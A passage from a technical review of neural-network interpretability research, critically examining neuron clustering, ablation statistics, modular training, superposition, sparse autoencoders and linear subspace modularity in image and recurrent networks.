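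The visualization score is the only score that doesn't depend on the network's classes. But like the activity-based links, it counts strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so the neurons in a high-scoring subcluster may react to the same image without all being active on it.

### From ranks to a Fisher statistic

Each subcluster gets a rank among its 19 random groups. There are 20 possible places, which the researchers number from 0.025 for a subcluster that beats all 19 random groups, through 0.075 for one that beats 18, to 0.975 for one that beats none. They then combine the ranks p₁ to pₙ of all the subcluster in a network into the Fisher statistic:

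F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

First place contributes 3.69 to the sum and last place 0.03. If the clusters were no better than random groups, every place would be equally likely, and F would average 0.98. A higher value means more subclusters ranked near the top than expected.

Suppose a network has four subclusters, two of which beat all their random groups while the other two lose to all of theirs. The ranks are 0.025, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.975. Their average is 0.5, exactly in the middle, but F is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.03 + 0.03)/4 = 1.86. A few special subclusters can therefore give a network a high Fisher statistic even if the rest do worse than random groups. (Four subclusters are too few to be convincing, since chance would produce an F this high about 6% of the time. With eight subclusters in the same pattern, it would do so about 2% of the time.)

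Hod and colleagues consider a high Fisher statistic a positive result even when it comes from a few special subclusters. They want to find parts of a network worth studying, so it doesn't matter if most clusters are ordinary. But the statistic can't support the claim that a network consists of specialized parts.

They also use an effect measure to describe the typical subcluster. They calculate 2x/(x + μ) for each subcluster, where x is its result and μ is the average result of its random groups, and then average these scores over all subclusters. Scores run from 0 to 2, and a subcluster that equals the average of its random groups scores 1. A score of 1.05 means the subcluster's result is about 10% higher than that average.

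They interpret an effect measure for importance below 1 as a sign that the subclusters are no more important than random groups on average. This is too pessimistic, because a subcluster can't score more than 2, however much its removal damages the network. Suppose that removing a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing either of two subclusters lowers it by 6, and removing either of the other two has no effect. The average drop for the four subclusters is 3 points, compared with 2 for random groups, but the effect measure is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75. Random groups compared with one another would also tend to score slightly below 1. A value above 1 is therefore good evidence that most subclusters stand out, but a value slightly below 1 is weak evidence about the average damage.

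### Most networks have some important clusters

The table gives results for clusters that the researchers found using the weights of the whole network. They did not report ablations for VGG-19 or visualization scores for ResNet18.

| Network | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Visualization, Fisher | Visualization, effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.32 | 1.003 |
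| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.10 | 0.998 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.46 | 0.871 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.72 | 1.043 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.061 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | – | – |

All the Fisher statistics for importance were above 0.98. Including the other three versions of clustering, 19 of the 20 importance results were significantly above chance after correcting for the number of tests. The exception was the small convolutional network with weight-based clusters from one layer at a time.

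The results for VGG-16 and ResNet18 are both significant but very different. ResNet18's 1.42 would result if about a fifth of its subclusters beat all 19 random groups, instead of the expected twentieth, and the rest were spread evenly over the other places. On the same assumption, VGG-16's 2.54 would require about three fifths to beat all 19. The effect measures fit this difference. If every subcluster had the same advantage, VGG-16's 1.205 would correspond to about 50% more damage than from random groups, and ResNet18's 0.926 to about 14% less. So clustering found many important groups in VGG-16, but in ResNet18 it may have found only a few among many ordinary ones.

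VGG-16 was also unusual in that its effect measure for importance was clearly above 1 with all four versions of clustering. Of the 16 results for the other networks, only one was clearly above 1, at 1.123 for the fully connected network.

The visualization scores were significantly high in 15 of 20 cases. Four of the five failures came from the small convolutional network. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, weight-based clusters scored roughly 10% to 20% higher than random groups, by the effect measure. In the CIFAR-10 network, activity-based clusters scored about twice as high as random groups.

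The activity-based result is partly circular. The clustering links two neurons if the sums of their absolute activations rise and fall together across images, and the visualization then looks for an image that makes the same sums large. Such neurons are easy to activate together with one image. The smaller advantage of the weight-based clusters is better evidence, because that clustering used no images. Even so, neurons with strong connections from the same earlier neurons receive similar input, so we should expect some similarity in what they respond to.

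None of the four versions was clearly best. Hod and colleagues found this surprising, since weights alone don't show how a network behaves on images and a single layer doesn't show the whole network. It's also surprising because Lange and colleagues found that different definitions of similarity can give quite different clusters, so two ways of clustering can get similar scores without finding the same groups. Using 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16 for the CIFAR-10 network mostly left the conclusions unchanged.

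### The damage was not concentrated in particular classes

The two class-based measures gave much weaker results. The table again covers weight-based clusters from the whole network. For entropy, an effect measure below 1 indicates coherence.

| Network | Class range, Fisher | Class range, effect | Entropy, Fisher | Entropy, effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.91 | 0.701 | 0.92 | 1.105 |
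| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.527 | 0.93 | 1.026 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.12 | 0.407 | 0.99 | 1.124 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.790 | 1.19 | 0.998 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.03 | 1.003 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.13 | 0.957 | 0.92 in a different test | – |

The researchers did not measure entropy for ResNet18. The 0.92 in its row is the class-range statistic for activity-based clusters from the whole network.

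Class range was significantly high in only 2 of 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 network, and entropy in at most 4 of 20. In VGG-16, ablating a subcluster did more damage than ablating a random group, but the class range was well below chance, so the damage was spread more evenly over the classes.

This doesn't rule out clusters for concepts that are not classes. But such concepts usually matter more for some classes than for others, as with Zhou and colleagues' bed and wheel neurons. Ablating a subcluster of wheel neurons should cause large losses on trucks and buses and almost none on birds. If many of VGG-16's subclusters were like this, their class ranges should have been wider than those of random groups.

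They may instead contain neurons for features that nearly every class needs, such as certain edges or textures. Or some ablations may be so destructive that they leave accuracy near zero on every class. The range then reflects only how accurate the network was on each class before ablation.

The CIFAR-10 network again has a high Fisher statistic (2.12) and a very low effect measure (0.407). A few of its subclusters seem to matter much more for some classes than for others, while most are less class-specific than random groups. Those few would be the natural place to look for a concept.

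Entropy may be a poor measure for ImageNet networks. Its effect measures for these networks were all between 0.991 and 1.004, so their outputs were almost equally uncertain on the synthetic images for real subclusters and for random groups. These images look very unlike photographs, so the networks' outputs on them may mean little.

### Two digits side by side

Hod and colleagues also used fully connected networks that take two MNIST digits side by side and output the last digit of their sum, as in Filan and colleagues' study. This task has two likely sub-tasks, one for each digit.

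To see what each first-layer neuron responds to, the researchers mapped the correlation between its activation and the brightness of each pixel across the test images. They averaged the maps within each subcluster, after reversing the signs of some so that neurons with opposite responses to the same pixels wouldn't cancel out. In all four versions of clustering, the maps for real subclusters mostly favoured one half of the image, and did so more clearly than the maps for random groups of the same size.

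The example shows that clustering can find groups of neurons with different functions, at least in the first layer. It was an easy case, though, since the graph of a fully connected network includes the input pixels, and weight-based clustering can group neurons simply because they connect strongly to pixels on the same side. "Left half of the image" is also a position, not a concept like "three" or "wheel", and the researchers compared the maps by eye.

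The later layers don't have to keep the two digits apart. Hod and colleagues point out that a network could use 100 hidden neurons, one for each pair of digits. Suppose earlier neurons indicate which digit is on each side, with a value of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A hidden neuron for "2 on the left, 7 on the right" adds the two relevant values and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both digits are present. It raises the output for 9. Each hidden layer in these networks is large enough for this solution, and no neuron in that layer would respond to just one of the two digits.

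### Clusters of copies

A cluster can be important and coherent without doing anything more than its individual neurons do. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons consists of ten sets of ten identical neurons, and the next layer needs only one neuron from each set. Clustering groups similar neurons together, so ablating a cluster removes a whole set and the network loses that feature. Ten random neurons will almost never include a whole set, so ablating them will almost never do any damage. The cluster therefore seems important, because ablating it does more damage than ablating any of the 19 random groups, and coherent, because a single image activates all its neurons.

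If the copies all detect beds, the cluster is a real group for "bed", although the researchers could have learned as much from a single neuron. But the copies could equally well respond to a pattern that nobody can name, and both measures would give the same results.

The concern is realistic because Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes the neurons in a cluster behave almost identically, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the main results were trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights. Hod and colleagues address this in an appendix with results for networks trained without this regularization. But in the preprint, the rows for these networks are identical in two tables that should contain different measurements. This looks like a copying error, so we can't use those rows to tell whether the results depend on redundancy.

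Ablating half of a subcluster could help show whether its neurons are interchangeable copies or each contribute something different. If they are copies, removing half should do little damage, but if they each contribute something different, removing either half should do more.

### Do clusters just collect influential neurons?

Each random group matches a subcluster in layer and number of neurons, but not in the size of the neurons' weights. Important subclusters might therefore just be groups of neurons with large weights, which Zhou and colleagues found more damaging to ablate.

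This explanation fits some networks better than others. The subclusters divide a layer's neurons between them, so if one has more than its share of influential neurons, others have less. This would produce a few very damaging subclusters and many nearly harmless ones, which gives a high Fisher statistic and an effect measure below 1. ResNet18 and the CIFAR-10 network show this pattern.

VGG-16 is harder to explain this way, because its effect measure for importance is above 1. Sorting neurons by influence could still produce that result if the influential neurons were mostly in small subclusters, or if removing several together did much more damage than removing each separately. But VGG-16's activity-based clusters were also important, with a Fisher statistic of 1.89 for the whole network. Those clusters depend on how each neuron ranks the images, which doesn't change if all its activations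 are multiplied by ten, so they are less likely to group neurons by weight.

The direct test would compare each subcluster with random groups of neurons that have similar weight norms. If ablating the subclusters still did more damage, large weights couldn't be the reason.

A neuron's overall activity also matters. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) grouped the neurons in each layer by selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity was a neuron's average activation on a chosen class minus its average on other classes, and magnitude was its average activation overall. They divided the neurons into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of these into four by magnitude, which gave a different set of 16 equal groups for each class.

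The researchers ablated each group in turn by setting it to zero, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its 1,000 answers. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. In all four networks, the most damaging group on average was the one with the highest selectivity and the highest magnitude. In AlexNet, it usually did far more damage than the neighbouring groups. Ablating it in the third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down by almost 300 places. For "junco", a kind of bird, the most damaging group was in a later layer, and no ablation moved the class by more than 60 places.

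Ablating the other groups of highly selective neurons often did little damage, even though those groups carried information about the class. Hayne and colleagues tested for this information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the class from one group's activations. Probes worked well both for groups that were highly selective for the class and for groups that responded much more to other classes. Yet ablating the second kind did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. Neurons can therefore have a consistent relationship to a class without being necessary for recognising it.

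Part of the effect of magnitude comes from the ablation method. Setting a neuron to zero changes nothing if it was already at zero and changes a lot if it was very active. Ablating a group of highly active neurons would therefore tend to do more damage, whatever the neurons respond to. This also applies to the ablations by Hod and colleagues, so their random groups should ideally match the subclusters in activity as well as in weight size.

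Hayne and colleagues also used class labels to form their groups of neurons, and they studied only selectivity for classes. Their results show what makes a group important, but not whether clustering without labels would find that group or whether it represents a concept people can name.

### From a special cluster to a named concept

Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to identify the sub-task that a cluster performs, or to show how clusters relate to one another. They also can't be sure that importance and coherence indicate a sub-task people would understand. They recommend using the method to screen networks for groups of neurons that deserve closer study.

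Even as a screen, the published statistics don't show whether the same subclusters are both important and coherent, because they combine the ranks for each measure separately. A network could get a high Fisher statistic for importance from one set of subclusters and a high one for visualization from another. To argue that a cluster implements a concept, a researcher would need both properties in the same subcluster. VGG-16 is the only ImageNet network with results for both measures, and those results are network-wide totals.

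Members of the group describe the results with different emphasis. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod et al., 2022) describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) reports that some, but not all, of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent. Filan's description fits the numbers better, especially for ResNet18.

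To find the concept, a researcher would have to apply the existing single-neuron tests to a subcluster that does well on both measures. The ablation test would need a stricter control, comparing the subcluster with other neurons that have similar weights and activity. Hod and colleagues suggest applying Network Dissection and measures of selectivity to clusters.

A cluster might still fail these tests even if its neurons together represent a concept, because the graph treats positive and negative links alike. A neuron that responds to beds and one that is suppressed by them could be in the same cluster, and averaging their activations would hide the concept. Learning a separate weight for each neuron, as Fong and Vedaldi did, would recover it.

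### Training networks to form clusters

If the clusters in ordinary networks are hard to separate, researchers can train networks to have clearer clusters. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) and *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) both take this approach after clustering ordinary networks.

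They clustered the neurons on both sides of a single layer of weights and measured how much of the weight stayed inside the clusters. In the 2025 version, this clusterability score is

C = (sum of w² over connections inside clusters) / (sum of w² over all connections)

If the weights had no structure, C would be about 1/k for k equal clusters, or 0.5 for two. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, C was only about 0.6 with two clusters, and it fell as the number of clusters rose. Grouping weights that had changed together during training helped slightly, but the clusters still interacted heavily.

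Golechha and colleagues concluded that such clusters are of little use for interpretation, because nobody could study one without the others. This agrees with Filan and colleagues' finding that most of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it. However, Hod and colleagues asked a different question. A group of neurons can carry a concept even if it has many connections to other groups, and the low clusterability scores don't show what the neurons in each cluster respond to.

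To get separate clusters, the researchers changed the training objective to reward connections inside clusters and penalise those between them. In 2024 they trained the network for one pass through the data, clustered its neurons, and continued training with the new objective for ten more passes. This raised clusterability to 0.99. By 2025 they had found that the initial clustering made no lasting difference, so they divided the neurons into equal blocks before training. The researchers therefore imposed the clusters, and the network learned to work within them.

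Golechha and colleagues then tested a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, switching off one cluster at a time to see whether it was necessary for recognising a class, and switching off the other three to see whether it was sufficient. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another was for trucks. A third worked mainly for ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. The researchers suggest that this is because all three have a pointed front. The cluster might equally well respond to blue backgrounds, since ships, airplanes and birds often appear against water or sky. Testing it on pictures of ships on land could help to decide between these explanations.

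To test sufficiency, the researchers kept only that cluster and measured the share of deer images that the network labelled "deer". The network would score 100% on this test even if it labelled every image "deer". Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their test on ski resorts by also counting false alarms.

The full network was right more than 95% of the time for every class, although it has just one convolutional layer with 16 channels. The much deeper VGG networks in Hod and colleagues' study reached at most 91% on new CIFAR-10 images. The 95% figure was therefore probably measured on training images, and the clusters might divide up new images less neatly.

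The researchers also measured how much of the network each class needs. They removed the connections that did not contribute to recognising a class and counted the rest. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks needed 61% more connections on average than the modular ones. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but some of this reduction follows directly from the training. With four equal clusters, about three quarters of the possible connections in a layer run between clusters, and the new objective pushes those towards zero.

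Training for modularity can therefore produce groups that matter for particular classes, which clustering mostly failed to find in ordinary networks. But this can't show that the ordinary networks already had those groups. The specialization Golechha and colleagues measured is also for classes. Their idea about pointed fronts is the closest they come to identifying a concept the classes share.

Researchers who start from known tasks can find separable groups of neurons without changing the training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for a task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as social reasoning, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. They chose the neurons by estimated effect on each task, so the result doesn't show that clustering without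 labels would have found the same groups.

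## What if concepts do not line up with neurons?

A clustering algorithm can only sort whole neurons into groups. If one neuron carries two unrelated concepts, the algorithm can't split it between two groups. Some researchers therefore look for concepts in directions that combine many neurons, or in individual weights.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Olah and colleagues describe neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images that activate the neuron show cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no feature common to all three. The neuron therefore seems to be polysemantic rather than a detector for one broader, unnamed concept, even though headlights and a grille can look like a face.

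Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 pairs of meanings. *PURE* (2024) keeps the neuron but separates its meanings by identifying the circuits relevant to each of its features. Most other work stops using single neurons as the unit of analysis.

### Three features in two neurons

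Suppose again that neuron A responds to beds and waterfalls, and neuron B to beds and trucks. A bed produces the activations (1, 1), a waterfall (1, 0) and a truck (0, 1). Each feature has its own direction in the plane whose axes are A and B. The next layer can tell them apart with three neurons of its own:

- bed = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- waterfall = ReLU(A − B)
- truck = ReLU(B − A)

Each of these is 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. Two neurons therefore store three features, which is a small example of superposition. But a photograph with both a waterfall and a truck also produces (1, 1), so the next layer wrongly detects a bed. This works well only if such photographs are rare.

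The table shows what the next layer detects after three kinds of damage. The last column shows the result of removing the direction (1, 1) by subtracting the average of A and B from each.

| In the image | A ablated | B ablated | Direction (1, 1) removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | truck | waterfall | nothing |
| Waterfall | nothing | waterfall | waterfall |
| Truck | truck | nothing | truck |

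Ablating neuron A destroys the waterfall feature, turns the bed feature into the truck feature, and leaves the truck feature unchanged. Removing a direction can remove the bed feature alone, which no ablation of neurons can do. This doesn't work for waterfalls, because removing their direction, (1, 0), is the same as ablating A.

Clustering can't solve this problem. If A and B are in separate clusters, neither cluster contains everything needed to recognise a bed, and if they are in the same cluster, that cluster contains all three features. The problem doesn't depend on the algorithm or the size of the layer, because two concepts that share a neuron can't each have a complete cluster when the clusters are disjoint.

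Large layers have room for much more sharing. Olah and colleagues point out that a space with n axes has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 256 neurons, the similarity between two random directions falls outside ±0.2 only about once or twice in a thousand tries. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions would interfere with each other only slightly.

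A neuron can also be polysemantic even when a layer has enough neurons for all its features, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this case from superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the layer's activations by 45 degrees aligns each feature with its own axis. No rotation can give three features their own axes in a layer with two neurons.

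### What sparse autoencoders find in InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It learns a set of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and describes each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how active it is, which is never below zero, and b is a constant. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of this description plus a penalty λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), which keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. The method needs no concept labels, but the researcher chooses the number of directions and the penalty strength λ.

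The penalty can help the autoencoder find the bed feature in the two-neuron example. If every direction has length 1, the autoencoder could describe a bed as a waterfall plus a truck, with a total activity of 2. A separate direction for beds, halfway between them, needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate direction if the autoencoder has one to spare.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Some of the curve features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, as earlier researchers had done with the neurons. She also looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, to avoid judging a feature only by the images that activated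 it most.

The autoencoders also split some neurons that were hard to describe. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise neuron 44 in one early layer, which the autoencoders showed contributes to separate features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Neuron 376 in layer 3b, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

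The results were less clear for neuron 359 in layer 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a feature for each orientation, but also a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The third feature's maximum activation fell, while those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

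Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't try to show that they are typical. Gorton also didn't ablate the features, so the cases show what the features respond to but not whether the network uses them.

Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of layer 3b and measured how much of each feature's positive weight was on neurons in the branch known for curves. The highest share was about 80%, and the features concentrated in that branch tended to be curve detectors. Many other features were spread over several branches. A cluster containing exactly the neurons in the curve branch would be a good first guess for curves, but every curve feature would also include neurons outside it.

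In later layers, the degree of branch specialisation varies. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports specialised branches in layers 4a to 4e. In a preliminary experiment on layer 5b, Gorton found a small fraction of features concentrated in one branch and most spread across branches.

### Are autoencoder features better than raw neurons?

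The most striking numbers in favour of autoencoders come from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each neuron or autoencoder feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. A separate vision model measures the similarity of every pair of images, and each pair is weighted by the product of the neuron's or feature's activations on the two images, with each activation scaled to run from 0 to 1.

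The best raw neuron in each of five layers scored 0.01. The best features of one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when it had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In a study, 71 people saw two sets of images at a time and chose the more focused one. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time on average, and 93.5% when the two scores were very far apart.

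The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 probably exaggerates the improvement. These are the scores of the best unit of each kind, and an autoencoder with 64 times as many units has many more chances to produce a very high one. A feature that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would score almost 1. (This assumes that the researchers divided by the total weight of the pairs. The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs, and a feature active on 1% of images could then score at most 0.0001.)

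The score also puts raw neurons at a disadvantage. A raw neuron in these layers can be positive or negative, so after scaling, its activation on an ordinary image will typically be near 0.5. A pair of ordinary images then counts a quarter as much as the two most activating images, and there are far more ordinary pairs. So the neuron's score will be close to the average similarity of any two images, even if its top images all show parrots. Comparing only the top images of each neuron and feature would be fairer.

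Steering experiments provide a different kind of evidence. The researchers connected their autoencoder to LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to answer questions about pictures. By setting a single feature to a chosen value, they could insert its concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, which shows that the later parts of the model respond to that feature's direction. But an artificial value can have effects that the feature's normal values wouldn't, so steering alone doesn't show how much the model ordinarily relies on the feature.

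### Reading and writing a concept

The direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the activations. In the example with two neurons, a waterfall raises A and doesn't change B, so it moves the activations along (1, 0). But the next layer detects waterfalls with A − B, the direction (1, −1), because it has to subtract B to keep beds from counting as waterfalls.

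Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a reading direction and a writing direction for each concept, without labels. The reading direction shows where in an image the concept is. Changing activations along the writing direction tests whether the concept affects the network's answer. They find the pairs by grouping activations by direction and using the network's predictions to favour concepts that influence it. They then name the concepts with Network Dissection.

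On artificial data with known directions, the method recovered the right pairs. In real networks, its directions often scored substantially better on interpretability than those from PCA and NMF, two standard ways of splitting activations into components. All three methods produce mixtures of neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method improves on single neurons.

### Looking for modules among the weights

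In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) raise another objection to grouping neurons. They regard neurons as wires that carry signals and weights as the parts that compute, so two functions could share all their neurons and still use different weights.

To find the weights that a function needs, the researchers freeze the trained network and learn an on/off switch for every weight. Each switch starts with a 0.9 probability of being on. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the network does well on the chosen function, while a penalty pushes them down. Weights that the function doesn't need therefore tend to switch off. After training, the researchers keep every weight whose probability is above one half.

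Researchers applied this method to networks trained to add two separate pairs of numbers. The networks mostly used different weights for the two sums, although the same weights could have done both. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, a simple feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, but the first only 20% of the time. A search for the one place where a network performs a function can therefore fail because the network has learned the function twice, which is a separate problem from superposition.

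For image classifiers, the researchers used CIFAR-10. They learned one set of switches on all ten classes and another on the nine left after removing one, such as airplanes. Weights needed only to recognize airplanes should switch off in the second set. The researchers kept the output layer's switches from the first set, so the network could still output "airplane".

Removing the weights for one class from a small convolutional network lowered accuracy on that class by 40% to 60%, with only a small drop on other classes. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop on the targeted class reached almost 100%. Dropout made the effect stronger, which fits the link between dropout and clusterability that Filan and colleagues found. When the airplane weights were removed, the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often appear against blue backgrounds.

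This is good evidence that a class can depend on weights that other classes hardly need, but the method may overstate how separate those weights are. While the switches were learning from nine classes, "airplane" was never a right answer, so switching off weights that favour "airplane" could improve the result. Some of those weights may also have been used for other things. The researchers chose the classes in advance, so they didn't test whether concepts that several classes share, such as wings, have weights of their own.

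### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ask whether two functions can be separable even when they use the same neurons. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the new values into three parts, one for each function and one for everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

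- Neuron-level modularity: each function has its own set of neurons. Q may only reorder the neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity: each function has its own subspace after a rotation of the layer. Q must keep all lengths and angles the same (QᵀQ = I).
- Linear modularity: each function has its own subspace after an invertible linear map, which may also stretch and shear the space. A limit on how unevenly Q stretches different directions keeps the map from becoming too extreme.

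Each level includes the one before it, because reordering is a special kind of rotation and a rotation is a special kind of linear map. At every level, removing either function's part must impair that function and leave the other intact.

Beds and waterfalls in neurons A and B show why the third level is useful. Their directions, (1, 1) and (1, 0), are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. But the new values B and A − B separate them, since a bed gives (1, 0) and a waterfall gives (0, 1). Adding trucks makes this impossible, because an invertible map from two values gives only two axes for three features. Linear modularity therefore doesn't solve superposition, and Saha and colleagues treat the two as separate questions.

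They measure double dissociation with an index:

DDI = max(0, smaller target drop − larger side effect)

A target drop is the accuracy lost on a function when its own part is removed, and a side effect is the accuracy lost on the other function. In one experiment, networks received noisy motion and colour, with a signal indicating which one to report. Removing the motion part lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Removing the colour part lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Accuracy was 87% before any removal and guessing gives 50%, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37.

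Only a linear map achieved this separation. Neuron groups and rotations had an index near zero for every subspace size tested. The single direction that best predicted the motion signal fit it well (R² = 0.77), but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The main experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. The networks had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks. The researchers compared two tasks that share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained some networks with tanh, an activation function that squeezes values between −1 and 1, and others with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

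| Level | DDI, tanh | DDI, softplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

For the first row, the researchers assigned neurons to tasks by how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. Searching for a better assignment raised the tanh result only to 0.08. Someone who ablated groups of neurons in the tanh network would therefore conclude that the two tasks can't be separated, even though a rotation separates them fairly well.

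The exact figures need some caution, because 0.47 is the best result from all the linear settings the researchers tried, and the search doesn't always find the best linear map. In the softplus network, the linear map it found did slightly worse than the rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map.

### Content and style in image models

In image models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate content (what a photograph shows) from style (its textures, colours and artistic rendering). They repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They required one part of the transformed activations to be similar for the same photograph in different styles, and another part to be similar for different photographs in the same style.

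The result was tested on 100 new photographs, each rendered in the same 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The test found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the content part and in the style part, and counted how many shared its content or its style. The style score is the share of same-style neighbours in the style part divided by their share in the content part. The content score is the share of same-content neighbours in the content part divided by their share in the style part. A score of 1 means no separation.

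| Map | Swin-Base, style | Swin-Base, content | VGG-19, style | VGG-19, content | ResNet-50, style | ResNet-50, content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordered neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Saha and colleagues found no assignment of neurons that separated content from style in Swin-Base, a transformer, but a linear map separated them clearly. Other transformers and most of the convolutional networks showed the same pattern, as did language models when the researchers separated grammar from meaning. The ResNets were the exception, and Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks encode style in a form that linear maps can't easily separate, though the content scores were also close to 1.

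Saha and colleagues write in the abstract that content and style "dissociate under subspace ablation", but for image models their methods section describes only the neighbour test. They did not remove the content part and check whether the network could still recognise objects, which they list as a next step. The image results therefore show that content and style information can be separated, but not whether the network uses them separately.

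The neighbour test also depends on distances, which a linear map can change. If style causes only faint differences in a layer, the map can stretch those differences until they dominate the distances. Some maps in the experiments stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, although the separation also appeared with much milder maps. Part of the linear map's advantage over rotation may therefore come from amplifying faint information.

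### Could a flexible map find such subspaces anyway?

A supervised search with thousands of adjustable numbers might find a "content" subspace in almost anything. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this:

- They shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base. All the scores then stayed near chance.
- In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers had 0.010. The properly trained maps had 0.261.
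- For two pairs of tasks that share their main computation, the best linear map in any setting had an index of only about 0.05 or less.
- They tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was. This should be impossible, since the content determines the digit, and the method did fail.

These controls largely rule out the possibility that the method can fit any labels, but linear modularity may still be easy to achieve for distinctions the network does encode. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of activations. Unless the weights for "bedroom" and "coast" are proportional, a linear map can turn the two scores into separate values. Setting the bedroom value to zero then makes the bedroom score the same for every image and leaves the coast score unchanged. Almost any two classes would therefore count as linearly modular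 in that layer, even in a network that nobody would call modular.

The test is harder for recurrent networks, because they feed the altered activity back through their activation function at every step. The failures on related tasks confirm that recurrent networks don't pass it automatically. Orthogonal modularity is also a stronger claim than linear modularity, so the 0.37 for rotation is in some ways more informative than the 0.47.

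### Do neurons still matter?

Some evidence from AlexNet favors single neurons. A random rotation destroyed most of the concept detectors, and disabling single neurons hurt particular classes more than removing random mixtures did. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study in which neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations. Bau and colleagues' test of whole layers against a labelled dataset is better evidence, at least for the networks they studied.

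But these results compare neurons only with random mixtures, while autoencoders and Saha and colleagues' maps look for good ones.

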